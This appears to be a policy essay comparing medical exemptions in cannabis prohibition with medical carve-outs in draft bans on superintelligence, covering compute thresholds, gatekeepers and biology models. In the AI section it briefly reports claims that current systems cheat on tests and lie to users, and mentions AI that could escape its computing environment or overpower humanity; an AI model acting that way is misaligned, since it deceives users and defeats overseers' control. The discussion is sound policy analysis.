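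Medical programs also let researchers test one of the opponents' main warnings, that medical laws would increase cannabis use among teenagers. They found little credible evidence of an increase, and Colorado's campaigners used a survey of this kind in 2012. However, findings about medical shops do not show what will happen when every adult can buy cannabis, and the Washington campaign won in the same year even though nobody considered its medical market a model. The evidence probably helped campaigners answer an objection, but there is no sign that it decided a vote.

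The industry's role is the weakest of the five in the early years. *Bootleggers, Baptists, bureaucrats, and bongs* (Rauch and Wallach, 2016) lists medical marijuana businesses among the interests that opposed legalization for many years, alongside moral and public-health opponents, drug treatment providers and law enforcement. That fits the behavior of California's growers in 2010 and Washington's medical shops in 2012. Oregon voters rejected a medical supply system in 2010 (Vote Smart) but approved recreational sales four years later. Medical companies became important backers only later, in Missouri, Ohio and Florida. They may have brought legalization forward in Missouri, where the measure passed narrowly, but they cannot explain why states began legalizing.

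Federal tolerance of medical sales is a stronger candidate. States had been taxing those sales without federal interference, so campaigners could cite them when promising revenue from recreational sales. That promise mattered if Vann is right that states with more newspaper coverage of cannabis revenue legalized sooner. But tolerance of medical sales did not guarantee tolerance of recreational ones. Before California's 2010 vote, Obama's drug policy director, Gil Kerlikowske, called legalization "for any purpose" a "non-starter," a remark that the Heritage Foundation's *Legalizing Marijuana* quoted against the measure. Colorado and Washington voters approved legalization nine months before the Justice Department said in the Cole memo that it would stand aside. Voters and legislators elsewhere continued to legalize after Sessions withdrew the memo in 2018.

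### What the statistical studies found

Vann's dissertation contains the most direct statistical test of the claim. He followed 49 states from 1990 to 2016, leaving out Alaska because its data were unreliable. His method, event history analysis, estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the rate at which states legalize, counting only those that have not yet done so. The factors he tested included:

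- party control of the state government and the Democratic share of the presidential vote
- how evenly voters were split between the parties
- support for legalization in opinion polls
- the share of neighboring states that had already legalized
- the amount of positive coverage and of coverage about revenue in newspapers
- the number of times a medical cannabis measure had been on the state's ballot

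States that had held more votes on medical measures legalized recreational use faster in all four versions of Vann's model, as did states with a larger Democratic vote and closer competition between the parties. Democratic control of the state government made no clear difference. Vann concludes that a medical law can help lead to recreational legalization. The law creates a group of patients who benefit from it, and they make it harder to reverse and easier to extend. Political scientists call this policy feedback, meaning that a law changes people's interests and beliefs and so changes what can pass next.

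The result is much less secure than it sounds, because only seven of the 49 states had legalized by the end of 2016 and the fullest version of the model estimates separate effects for twelve factors. With so few cases, the estimates vary widely between versions. In the simplest version, each earlier medical measure multiplies the rate of legalization by about ten. In the fullest version, it multiplies the rate by more than 2,000, which is not credible and makes the smaller figure hard to trust too.

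Another problem is that Vann counted votes on medical measures, not medical laws, so New Jersey and Vermont, whose legislators had passed medical laws, counted as having no medical history. All seven legalizing states acted by initiative, and a state without initiatives could not have followed them by that route, but the model does not account for whether a state has initiatives. Vann's finding may therefore mean only that some states let citizens write laws, and that citizens there did so for medical cannabis first and recreational cannabis later.

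Other studies suggest that the same conditions lead states to pass both medical and recreational laws. *Social and Political Factors Associated With State-Level Legalization of Cannabis* (2019) compared states by their population, economy, culture, politics and other drug and social policies, and found that laws decriminalizing possession spread in the same pattern as those allowing medical and recreational sales. Valentine (2020), in *Marijuana Policy Diffusion In The United States*, ran event history models on all fifty states and found that liberal and Democratic states were more likely to adopt either medical or recreational laws, and that states generally did so when their finances were good. He also found that both kinds of law spread among neighboring states. Vann found no such effect for recreational laws, perhaps because few states had a neighbor that had legalized by 2016.

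Eleven states decriminalized cannabis possession in the 1970s, well before any of them had a working medical exemption. Eight of those eleven have since legalized recreational use, compared with sixteen of the other thirty-nine. Five of the first eight states to legalize were among the eleven. States like Oregon, Alaska and Colorado were lenient toward cannabis a generation before their medical programs existed, and whatever made them lenient probably helps explain both their medical and their recreational laws.

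Two other studies are less useful here than their subjects suggest. *The Political Economy of Medical Marijuana* (Elsea, 2014) tested whether police unions and police income from seized property had held back medical laws between 1990 and 2010, and found no effect of either. This answers a claim popular among activists but does not show what medical laws led to. *Influence of Socio-Ecological and Economic Correlates on Marijuana Legalization Policy* (Salehin and Pillai, 2025) scored each state 1 for no legalization, 2 for medical and 3 for both, and found significant associations between the scores and household income, schooling, and teenagers' cannabis use and religious activity. But it measured most of these conditions in 2018 and 2019, after the laws had passed, so the laws could have caused some of the differences.

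*The Grassroots of Grass* (2020) analyzed 32 cannabis initiatives from 2004 to 2016, so many that they must include medical measures as well as recreational ones. After adjusting for one unusual result, it found that only the year of the vote still predicted whether a measure passed, and that campaign money mattered less. Each additional year roughly doubled the odds of passing. A measure with a 25 percent chance one year would have had about a 40 percent chance the next year and a better than even chance the year after that. This pattern fits a steady rise in public support, but later votes also followed more years of experience with medical shops.

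### The rise in public support

The main rival explanation is that Americans changed their minds about cannabis for reasons unrelated to the exemptions, and the laws followed. In Gallup polls, support for legalization rose from 25 percent in 1995 to 60 percent in 2016. It had reached 50 percent by 2011, a year before the first recreational laws, according to Roffman's *Legalization of Marijuana* (2013). The Brookings Institution's *The nation continues to embrace marijuana legalization* argued that public opinion would change politicians' minds, not the other way round. It also pointed out that politicians who had already supported legalization did not seem to have suffered for it.

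Support for same-sex marriage rose at almost the same pace as support for legalizing cannabis, from 27 percent in Gallup's 1996 poll to 61 percent in 2016. Medical exemptions can't explain that change, so Americans could presumably have become more tolerant of cannabis without them too.

The comparison is strong but not decisive. Same-sex marriage also had partial steps, since several states offered civil unions or domestic partnerships before they allowed marriage. Seeing that civil unions did no harm may have made marriage easier to accept, just as seeing medical shops may have made recreational ones easier to accept. A general change in values also cannot be the whole explanation. Marc Mauer of the Sentencing Project, a criminal justice campaign group, told PolitiFact that the crack cocaine laws were enforced as unequally as the cannabis laws, yet few people wanted to legalize crack. Cannabis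 had other advantages over crack, though, above all that far more Americans had tried it and thought it fairly harmless.

In 2019, the sociologists Jacob Felson, Amy Adamczyk and Christopher Thomas used two national surveys and word counts from the *New York Times* to study why support for legalization had grown. They found that most of the change came from people of every age group changing their minds, although many people had expected it to come mainly from younger supporters replacing older opponents who died. Support rose among men and women, Democrats and Republicans, and the religious and the secular. Increased cannabis use explained very little of the change. They thought the likelier causes were a decline in religious affiliation, less support for harsh punishment, and the media's increasing treatment of cannabis as a medical subject.

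Their study can support either side. They found that legalization in one state did not change attitudes in neighboring states, which counts against the idea that people began to support legalization after seeing legal cannabis nearby. But they thought news coverage of medical cannabis had helped change attitudes, and much of that coverage existed because states were voting on medical laws and running medical programs. Some of it would have appeared anyway, because AIDS patients and their doctors were already telling reporters about cannabis before 1996.

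The dates are also consistent with both explanations. Hudak and Stenglein describe twenty years of stagnant support for legalization from the late 1970s to the late 1990s, followed by slow and steady growth. Support therefore began to rise at about the time the first medical laws passed, as believers in the wedge would expect, but that was also when support for same-sex marriage began to rise.

Salehin and Pillai report that Gallup found 70 percent of Americans in favor of legalization in November 2023, including 55 percent of Republicans. By late 2025 national support had fallen to 64 percent, mostly because Republicans had turned against legalization. The medical programs were still running, so support can fall as well as rise while an exemption is in force.

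Public opinion seems to explain better than the medical exemptions why recreational legalization happened at all. The exemptions probably brought it forward in some states, most plausibly by a few years in Colorado, where campaigners could point to licensed shops and the 2012 measure won only 55 percent of the vote. They also largely determined who owned the first recreational shops. It is much less likely that California or Massachusetts would still have a complete ban today if no state had ever passed a medical law.

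### Other drugs and other countries

American law has long allowed medical use of several drugs that it otherwise bans. Doctors prescribe morphine for severe pain, and surgeons use cocaine to numb the nose and throat. Both drugs are in Schedule II. Dronabinol, the synthetic THC that the FDA approved in 1985, moved from Schedule II to Schedule III in 1999. None of these exceptions led to a legal market for the general public.

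A medical exemption can widen enormously without weakening support for the prohibition around it, as the exemption for opioids did. During the 1990s, drug companies persuaded doctors to prescribe opioids for ordinary back pain and arthritis as well as for cancer and surgery, and many pills reached people who had no prescription. The exemption grew far beyond what its defenders had described, much as California's medical cannabis exemption did. But when the deaths mounted, officials tightened the rules, and hardly anyone proposed selling opioids to all adults.

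One reason is the danger of the drugs, and another is how people get them. A company has to prove that each product works before selling it, a doctor has to prescribe it, and a pharmacist dispenses it. None of them needs or wants a shop that sells to everyone. The medical cannabis laws instead created dispensaries, which can serve recreational customers as soon as the law changes.

Dronabinol is the best comparison because it has the same active ingredient as cannabis. It led to no campaign for open sale, but it is a slow-acting capsule that few recreational users would choose. It therefore cannot show whether smoked cannabis, sold in pharmacies on prescription, would have remained only a medicine.

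Foreign countries have tried more combinations than American states have.

| Country | Medical access | Recreational use |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | National program from 2001 | Legal sale from 2018 |
| Germany | Prescriptions from 2017 | Possession, home growing and clubs from 2024, but no shops |
| Uruguay | No medical market before 2013 | Legalized in 2013, with pharmacy sales from 2017 |
| Thailand | Legal from 2019 | Open sale from 2022, medical sale only from 2025 |
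| Britain | Specialist prescriptions from 2018 | Still illegal |

Canada came closest to the American pattern. In 2000 an Ontario appeals court ruled for Terrance Parker, a man with epilepsy, and held that the national ban was unconstitutional without a medical exemption. The government set up a medical program the next year, and later court rulings forced it to widen access. By 2014 licensed companies were growing cannabis for patients, and they supplied most of the first recreational shops in 2018. But Justin Trudeau's Liberal Party had promised legalization before it won the 2015 election, and with a majority it could carry out that promise whatever the medical industry wanted.

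Germany's 2024 law that let adults grow and possess cannabis also took medical cannabis off the list of narcotics, which made it much easier to prescribe. Online clinics began issuing prescriptions based on a questionnaire, and imports of medical cannabis rose sharply. Because the law did not allow recreational shops, the medical exemption became the easiest way to buy cannabis legally. The next government set out to restrict online prescribing.

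Uruguay legalized recreational cannabis without having a medical market first. President José Mujica's government wanted to take business away from drug traffickers, and it passed the law even though polls showed that most Uruguayans opposed it. So a government that is determined enough can legalize without a medical exemption or a change in public opinion. American states are different because many of them left the decision to voters.

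Thailand loosened its cannabis laws further than any American state and then tightened them again. It allowed medical use in 2019 and removed cannabis from its narcotics list in 2022 without first passing a law to regulate sales, and thousands of shops opened. In June 2025 the health ministry limited sales of cannabis flower to customers with a medical certificate. Like the backers of the Massachusetts repeal measure, Thai officials tried to end open sales and keep the medical exemption.

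Britain allowed doctors to prescribe cannabis in November 2018, after a public outcry over two boys with severe epilepsy whose families could not legally get the cannabis oil that controlled their seizures. Only specialist doctors may start a prescription. The National Health Service remains very reluctant to pay for unlicensed cannabis products, but private clinics now treat tens of thousands of patients, many for pain or anxiety. Recreational use is still a crime, and neither Labour nor the Conservatives propose to legalize it. This is some evidence that a prescription system can protect a prohibition. But Britain has had its exemption for only eight years, and the median American state that legalized recreational use did so eleven years after its medical exemption.

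Elsewhere in Europe, many countries had registered cannabis as a treatment while few had legalized recreational use, according to *Marijuana legalization and historical trends in marijuana use among US residents*. The Netherlands tolerated retail sale in coffee shops from the 1970s, decades before it set up its medical program in 2003. Medical and recreational access often occur together, but neither has reliably led to the other outside North America.

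### The argument that refusing a medical route undid prohibition

Some of this history supports almost the reverse of the wedge claim, that the federal government undid its own prohibition by refusing patients a proper medical route. On this view, if pharmacies had supplied cannabis on prescription in the 1980s, cancer and AIDS patients would have had no reason to campaign, and donors would have had no sympathetic cause to fund. No state would have needed buyers' clubs, letters of recommendation or dispensaries. Kevin Zeese had feared something like this in 1993.

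Good evidence supports the first half of the argument, that refusal pushed patients and their supporters toward broader laws. Most states had first made narrow requests, but by Elsea's count only seven of their research programs ever supplied the drug to a patient. The DEA then rejected its own judge's 1988 ruling, and the federal government closed its patient program in 1992. Four years later, California's voters approved an exemption far wider than anything those states had tried.

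The second half is more doubtful. It assumes that a working medical route would have satisfied enough people to save the prohibition. Germany allowed prescriptions, which public health insurers often paid for, and still legalized possession seven years later. In the United States, eight of the nine states that Williams and colleagues classed as having strict, medicalized programs have legalized recreational use. Those programs are an imperfect test, because they differed from pharmacy supply and most began after national opinion had shifted. But they give little support to the idea that careful medical regulation prevents recreational legalization.

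It is also unclear how much a friendlier government could have offered. Moving cannabis to Schedule II in 1988 would have made research easier, but pharmacies could not have sold the drug until a company won FDA approval for a standardized product. Some patients would have welcomed such a product, but others already had dronabinol and preferred to smoke. A man in his twenties who used cannabis every evening would have gained nothing from a cancer drug.

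The two theories are hard to test against each other using American history up to 2026, because the federal government refused a medical route while the states created broad exemptions. But they predict different outcomes for a place where patients can easily get cannabis through ordinary medicine. If medical exemptions lead to recreational legalization, such a place should legalize recreational use sooner than a similar place where patients have no access. If refusing medical access undoes a prohibition, the place with easy access should legalize later or not at all.

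The Justice Department's April 2026 order makes it possible to test the two arguments. In the sixteen medical-only states, dispensaries can now have lawful status under federal law, and patients have less to fear. If support for recreational legalization falls in those states relative to the rest of the country, that would support the refused-route argument, while a relative rise would support the wedge argument. Party politics will make the comparison harder to interpret, since most of the sixteen states are Republican and Republican opinion is already changing.

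A survey experiment would be a cleaner test. Researchers could tell half the participants that patients in their state can get cannabis from a pharmacy on prescription, tell the other half that patients cannot, and then ask everyone about recreational legalization. Psilocybin, the active compound in hallucinogenic mushrooms, would allow a similar test with real votes. Oregon voters approved its supervised use in 2020, when the FDA had approved no psilocybin medicine. If the FDA approves one, researchers could compare support for such measures before and after.

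Wisconsin may provide evidence sooner. If its new Democratic majority legalizes recreational use with only a low-THC law in place, that would show that a state can legalize without a broad medical exemption of its own. Exemptions elsewhere could still have contributed, because Wisconsin residents have spent years driving to shops in Illinois and Michigan, which both began with medical cannabis.

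## Medical exemptions in drafts of an AI ban, 2023–2026

No ban on superintelligence was in force anywhere by October 2026, so for AI there are only drafts to examine. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), whose latest version appeared in July 2026. It conceded that the political will to adopt it did not yet exist. That same month, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the workers were asking Washington to help build a plan for slowing AI down. The drafts already take different positions on medicine.

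### Why the drafts limit training compute

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that has long warned about superintelligence. Their case for a ban starts with how companies build AI. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well, instead of writing out its behavior themselves. Nobody can reliably read a system's goals from its weights or write goals into them. Current systems cheat on tests and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. If a system able to overpower humanity turned out to have the wrong goals, its developers would have no chance to fix the mistake.

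Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt. In a 2023 survey they cite, most AI researchers put the chance of an outcome that bad below 10 percent if AI came to outperform humans at every task, but 38 percent put it at 10 percent or more. Some researchers think a short pause would be enough, because AI systems could do much of the safety research themselves. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the safety problem or too unreliable to trust with it.

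The drafts limit the computation used to train AI as a substitute for limiting its abilities, which nobody can confidently predict before training. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, that it uses. Developers can estimate that total in advance, and inspectors can check it because large runs need thousands of specialized chips, most of which come from a few companies.

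A fixed limit gets weaker over time. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that took 10^24 FLOP to train would take less than 4 × 10^22 FLOP three years later. The MIRI drafts therefore also restrict research into more efficient training and let officials change the limits. Each time officials lowered a limit, more medical models would need permission.

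### The exemption clause of September 2025

MIRI's first draft, the "Treaty on the Prevention of Artificial Superintelligence," appeared in September 2025 on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek had used for its V3 model. Governments must report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to a new International Superintelligence Agency before the runs start. Smaller runs are unrestricted. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and nearly two years to reach 10^24.

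People could keep using the models they already had, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Patients would therefore keep whatever medical AI existed when the ban began.

If the agency does not answer a report within 30 days, the run counts as approved, much as Colorado treated unanswered patient applications. An overworked agency would therefore approve runs by default. But the agency can extend the period as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time, so a cautious agency could delay runs for years. A government's only remedy is to appeal to the agency's director or its Executive Council.

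The medical exemption is in a short clause at the end of the article. The clause lets the agency authorize "specific carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and "other activities" if the Director-General considers them safe and the Executive Council approves by a two-thirds vote. A carve-out can allow runs above 10^24 FLOP under the agency's oversight and can also create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

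Article III of *If Anyone Builds It* gives the council 15 members, including the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. Granting an exemption takes a two-thirds vote, so ten members could grant one if all 15 voted, and no great power could veto it alone. The council also appoints the Director-General by a two-thirds vote, for a four-year term renewable once.

Raising the limit for all AI would take fewer votes than exempting a single project, such as a cancer model. The Director-General can propose a new threshold, and if the members do not agree within 24 hours, a majority of those present decides. With the minimum of ten members present, six votes would be enough to raise the limit.

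Article II of *If Anyone Builds It* defines terms such as "AI chips" and "training run," but not "medical technology." A carve-out could cover one project or the whole field of medicine. The clause sets no maximum size for an exempt run, no end date for an exemption, and no limits on what the developer may do with the finished model. Like California's list of illnesses, which excluded nobody, the clause's list of purposes excludes nothing, because it includes the words "other activities."

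Under Article II, unauthorized AI development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence." A drug company that trained a protein model above the limits without an exemption would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, whatever its actual purpose. In MIRI's next version, other countries could respond to credible evidence of such an attempt with sanctions or, as a last resort, a cyber or military attack on the facility.

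### The versions of November 2025 and July 2026

That next version came out in November 2025, in a report by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). It replaces the worldwide agency with a coalition led by the United States and China. Both countries are the first members of a new Executive Council, which acts only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body runs the agreement from day to day, and any council member can veto its decisions.

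| Subject | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs under 10^22 FLOP | Free | Free |
| Runs from 10^22 to 10^24 | Report first; 30 days' silence means approval | Written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Runs over 10^24 | Banned | Banned |
| Who grants exemptions | Two thirds of the council | The technical body, unless a council member vetoes |
| Who judges safety | Director-General | Director-General |

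The list of exempt activities stayed the same, but the approval process changed. An applicant no longer has to win ten votes, because the technical body can grant an exemption that stands unless the United States or China objects. But either country can now block a medical project anywhere, including in the other country.

The rules for medium-sized runs became much stricter. Inspectors from both countries must be present at the training site and approve each run in writing, so developers can no longer proceed if they hear nothing back. Developers may also use only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the technical body keeps. The November report's commentary on the article still described these runs as needing "reporting but not approval," apparently a leftover from the earlier draft.

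The technical body's staff can examine all of a run's training data, which for a medical model may include patient records. The draft calls for logging and other safeguards to protect personal health information, and it forbids inspectors to take any data away. A hospital might still hesitate to open its files to officials from an international body, even for a run well below the ban's threshold.

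An exempt project could have more freedom than a smaller one without an exemption. The whitelist of approved methods covers only runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A medical run above that range would need the technical body's oversight, but the text would not limit it to those methods.

The November report has a separate exemption for research. The report restricts work that would make general AI more capable or much cheaper to train, but it permits and encourages research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery. Even medical research qualifies only if it does not advance "general cognitive capabilities." Researchers and organizations can ask the technical body to change what counts as restricted. The research exemption does not lift the compute limits, so a team could study better ways to design drugs but would still need a carve-out to train a model above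 10^24 FLOP.

The July 2026 version keeps the same thresholds and refers readers to the full report for the legal text. MIRI's *Summary*, an informal outline from May 2026, allows exceptions for specialized runs, "such as for narrow safety or medical purposes." The word "narrow" would rule out a general system that was also good at medicine, but the clause itself does not include that word.

Such gaps are easy to overstate, since the authors say they are neither policymakers nor experts in international law and offer the text as an illustration for governments to revise. But governments would have to decide whether "medical technology" covers general systems, because many of the AI models that doctors consult are general.

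### Biology models above the limit

Some developers would need the exemption immediately, because at least two published biology models took more than 10^24 FLOP to train.

ESM3, which EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, designs proteins. Its largest version has 98 billion weights, and the company reported that training it took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, 7 percent over the limit.

Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, analyzes and generates DNA sequences. Its largest version has about 40 billion weights and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per weight for each unit of training data:

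6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

That is more than twice the limit. A smaller version, with 7 billion weights and 2.4 trillion letters of training data, comes to about 10^23 FLOP. Under the November text, its developers would have needed written approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

The MIRI drafts would let laboratories keep using both models. But without an exemption, nobody could train a successor of the same size or give the large Evo 2 more than 10^23 FLOP of further training, which is less than a twentieth of the training compute it has already had.

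It is unclear whether either model would count as medical technology. ESM3's developers used it to design a new fluorescent protein, a kind of molecule biologists use as a marker. Evo 2's developers tested whether it could recognize harmful mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. Both are general biology tools that may lead to new treatments years later. A Director-General who took "medical technology" to mean devices and drugs would have to refuse them or admit them under "other activities."

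Evo 2 would raise two further problems. Its architecture is new, and the November text would bar medium-sized runs from using a new architecture until the technical body had whitelisted it. Its developers also excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data because they feared someone might use the model to design a dangerous virus. The Director-General would therefore have to consider misuse by people as well as how close the model came to superintelligence.

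Much medical AI would need no exemption. Systems that look for tumors in scans, for example, are usually trained with far less than 10^22 FLOP. The pressure for exemptions would come from developers of large biology models and of general models that doctors use.

### How other proposals treat medical AI

The oldest draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), allows no exceptions. It sets the same limit of 10^24 FLOP and requires safeguards for systems above 10^21. These rules apply to medical models as they do to any others. The treaty is also stricter than MIRI's drafts on existing models, because it forbids possessing or using any system above the limit. Laboratories would have to give up the largest versions of ESM3 and Evo 2. Governments could add rules for particular fields but could not relax the limit for medicine. Miotti expected the limit to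 fall as algorithms improved, and would let an international agency lift it only on compelling evidence that the agency could build human-level AI safely.

Miotti went on to lead ControlAI, a campaign group whose 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The plan's main prohibitions depend on what an AI system can do. They cover superintelligence, AI that improves other AI, and AI that can break out of the computer environment its developers put it in. They don't cover a medical system without such abilities, although a large one might still need a license.

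The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed, also bases its proposed ban on capability. It calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. The statement has no compute limit and no medical clause. Ordinary medical AI needs no exemption because the ban would cover only superintelligence. But a superintelligence built only to cure cancer would be prohibited too, and people who believe in AI's medical promise may want that system most.

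The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes regulating AI by both size and capability in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He suggests a limit of 10^27 FLOP for any training run, about 450 times what Evo 2 used, and another on how fast a system may run. Below those limits, his rules become stricter as a system becomes more autonomous, general and capable, so a narrow medical model would face light regulation.

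Aguirre's Keep the Future Human also describes metered licenses enforced through the chips themselves. A user may do only a set amount of training or computation before needing new permission, and a regulator can turn a model off by withholding that permission. A medical exemption on those terms would expire unless someone renewed it, while one under MIRI's clause would last until someone ended it.

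In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, recommended a slowdown instead of a lasting ban. In its scenario, *AI 2040*, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* describes a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries move slowly toward superintelligence and share nearly everything except their models' weights. Semafor calls it a temporary pause in frontier research. Axios mentions no separate rule for medicine. Such a slowdown would presumably affect a biology model only if officials counted the model as frontier AI.

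| Proposal | Main restriction | Treatment of medical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty (2023) | 10^24 FLOP | By size, with no exceptions |
| *A Narrow Path* (2024) | Dangerous capabilities | By capability |
| *Keep the Future Human* (2025) | 10^27 FLOP | By size, then by capability |
| MIRI's drafts (2025–2026) | 10^24 FLOP | By purpose, if the Director-General considers it safe |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Superintelligence | By capability |
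| *AI 2040* (2026) | Pace of frontier research | No separate rule reported |

Size is the easiest of these tests to apply, because inspectors can check the size of a planned run against the number of chips and the time it will use. A medical purpose is harder to verify, since a developer can train a model for medicine and later use it for something else. Capability is closest to what the drafters fear, but no one can measure it until training has begun.

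MIRI's exemption has the same difficulty. Scher and colleagues chose a compute limit because nobody can confidently predict what a large model will be able to do. But to exempt a medical run above that limit, the Director-General must judge it safe, which requires much the same prediction. Oversight during the run would help, since inspectors could test the model at intervals and stop training if they found worrying abilities. However, they would rely on those tests to catch a danger that the 10^24 limit was meant to keep anyone from approaching.

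## Whether the cannabis pattern would repeat under an AI ban

An argument from cannabis to AI needs four premises:

1. Medical exemptions from a prohibition tend to widen.
2. A wider exemption brings more users, more firms that serve them and more public familiarity with what the law bans.
3. Users, firms and familiarity weaken the prohibition.
4. A medical exemption in an AI ban would share the features that made this happen with cannabis.

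If all four are true, the medical exemption would make the AI ban easier to undo. This is an inference from the cannabis record. Scher and colleagues took the precedents for MIRI's draft agreement, which includes a medical clause, mainly from arms control.

### How well cannabis supports the general premises

State lists of qualifying conditions for medical cannabis grew far more often than they shrank, and medical use of opioids also grew enormously, without any ballot initiatives. But some exemptions, such as the federal patient program and the Texas low-THC law, stayed narrow for years. An exemption seems to widen when many people want to qualify and the person who can approve them finds it hard to refuse.

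A wider exemption clearly produced users and firms. Its effect on familiarity is harder to measure. *Implications of Medical and Recreational Marijuana Laws for Neuroscience Research* lists lower perceived harm and the normalization of cannabis among the ways medical laws might increase problematic use. In RAND's *Your Questions About Marijuana Legalization, Answered* (2016), the drug policy researcher Beau Kilmer said he understood why cautious people worried about creating a commercial industry that would later fight regulation.

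The AI industry, unlike the legal cannabis industry, would already be large before any medical exemption existed. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher 2025) compares it with the makers of CFCs, the chemicals that governments banned to protect the ozone layer. The CFC market was worth about $10 billion at the time of that ban, while the chip company Nvidia alone had a stock market value of $4 trillion. The size of a market and the value of a company are different measures, but the gap is still large. A medical exemption would therefore add little to the AI industry's political strength at first. But it would give existing AI companies a strong reason to become medical companies, because medicine would be one of the few lawful reasons to train a large model. The Massachusetts repeal measure would have given recreational cannabis shops a similar reason to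 apply for medical licenses.

The argument's weakest premise is that the users, firms and familiarity created by an exemption end the prohibition. Changing public opinion explains recreational legalization better than the medical exemptions do, and many medical growers and shop owners opposed recreational legalization.

But an AI ban could fail even if that premise were false. Cannabis prohibition ended in a state when voters or legislators repealed it. An AI ban could keep its full text and most of its public support and still fail, if one training run under a widening exemption produced the system the ban was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues write that no one can be allowed to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement "even once."

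Current public support for a ban is only limited evidence that the ban would last. The Townhall opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) cites a September poll in which most respondents, Trump voters included, favored an immediate halt to superintelligence development. Most Americans also opposed legal cannabis in the mid-1990s, before opinion shifted.

### Two bans with different gatekeepers

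The comparison with cannabis depends on the kind of ban. MIRI's November 2025 draft is an agreement between governments. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a ban in ordinary federal law, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that British lawmakers had their own bill.

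The American bill would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause work on any system trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The sponsors' summary does not mention a medical exemption. The House and Senate versions were still in committee in the fall, and Sanders planned to revive the legislation in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. He acknowledged AI's value in healthcare, so he would be at least partly sympathetic to a request for an exemption.

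The table compares cannabis with MIRI's draft, which has a medical clause to examine.

| Feature | Cannabis in the states | MIRI's November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended wording | "any other illness" that cannabis relieves | "other activities" that the Director-General considers safe |
| Gatekeeper | Thousands of competing doctors | One technical body, with US and Chinese vetoes |
| What the exemption allows | The banned plant itself | Anything from a protein model to a general one |
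| Who can change the rule | Voters, legislators and health officials | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Supply | Home growing and local shops | Chips from a few factories |
| Enforcement | Split between state and federal authorities | Each country at home, with American and Chinese checks |
| What safe exempt use proves | Something about recreational use | Little about superintelligence |

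### Wording and gatekeepers

O'Connell and Bou-Matar write that California's open-ended clause had the effect of "maximally broadening" the range of illnesses. MIRI's phrase "other activities" is just as open about purpose, but it comes with a safety test that an applicant's word cannot satisfy. Although a patient can truthfully report that cannabis helps him sleep, a developer cannot know that a model is safe before training it.

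A closed list might not help much. Colorado had one, but the doctors mattered more than the list, because a patient refused by one doctor could pay another. An AI developer would have only one technical body to ask. The governments on the Executive Council would fund that body, so unlike a clinic, it would not lose income by refusing. It would also handle far fewer applications than a state with 100,000 patients, so it could study each one closely.

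This difference removes the problem of shopping for a doctor, but the official in charge could still widen the exemptions. The closest counterpart to MIRI's Director-General is a state health commissioner. The commissioners of Minnesota and New Jersey were single gatekeepers, with staff and legal powers, and both widened their states' exemptions.

A single gatekeeper is also easier to replace than thousands of doctors. The American and Chinese governments would appoint the Director-General and could recall him. Under the American bill, the gatekeeper would be a cabinet secretary, and any new president could replace the secretary with someone friendlier to medical AI.

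### Whether the exemption allows the thing the ban is about

*Recreational Cannabis*, a commentary on the health risks of legalization, calls legal supply for nonmedical use "a very different public policy" from letting doctors recommend the drug. But the product is the same under both policies. A patient can share it with a friend, and a dispensary can serve every adult once it stops requiring a medical card.

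Medical AI covers very different products. A program that looks for tumors in scans is usually too small for the ban to reach. A large protein model may exceed the compute limit, but one trained only on proteins cannot plan a cyberattack or run a company. Having many such models would not bring the world closer to public use of superintelligence, whereas having many dispensaries did bring a state closer to recreational sales. A general model that reads patients' records and discusses their treatment is much more like cannabis, because the abilities that make it useful to a doctor also make it useful for almost anything else. Scher makes a related point about AI as a whole, that more powerful AI is directly more dangerous, whereas nuclear energy is easier to distinguish from nuclear weapons.

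The intoxicating gummies that qualified as legal hemp show the risk of relying on a narrow definition. A developer might likewise build a model that meets every legal test for a medical product but can still do general work.

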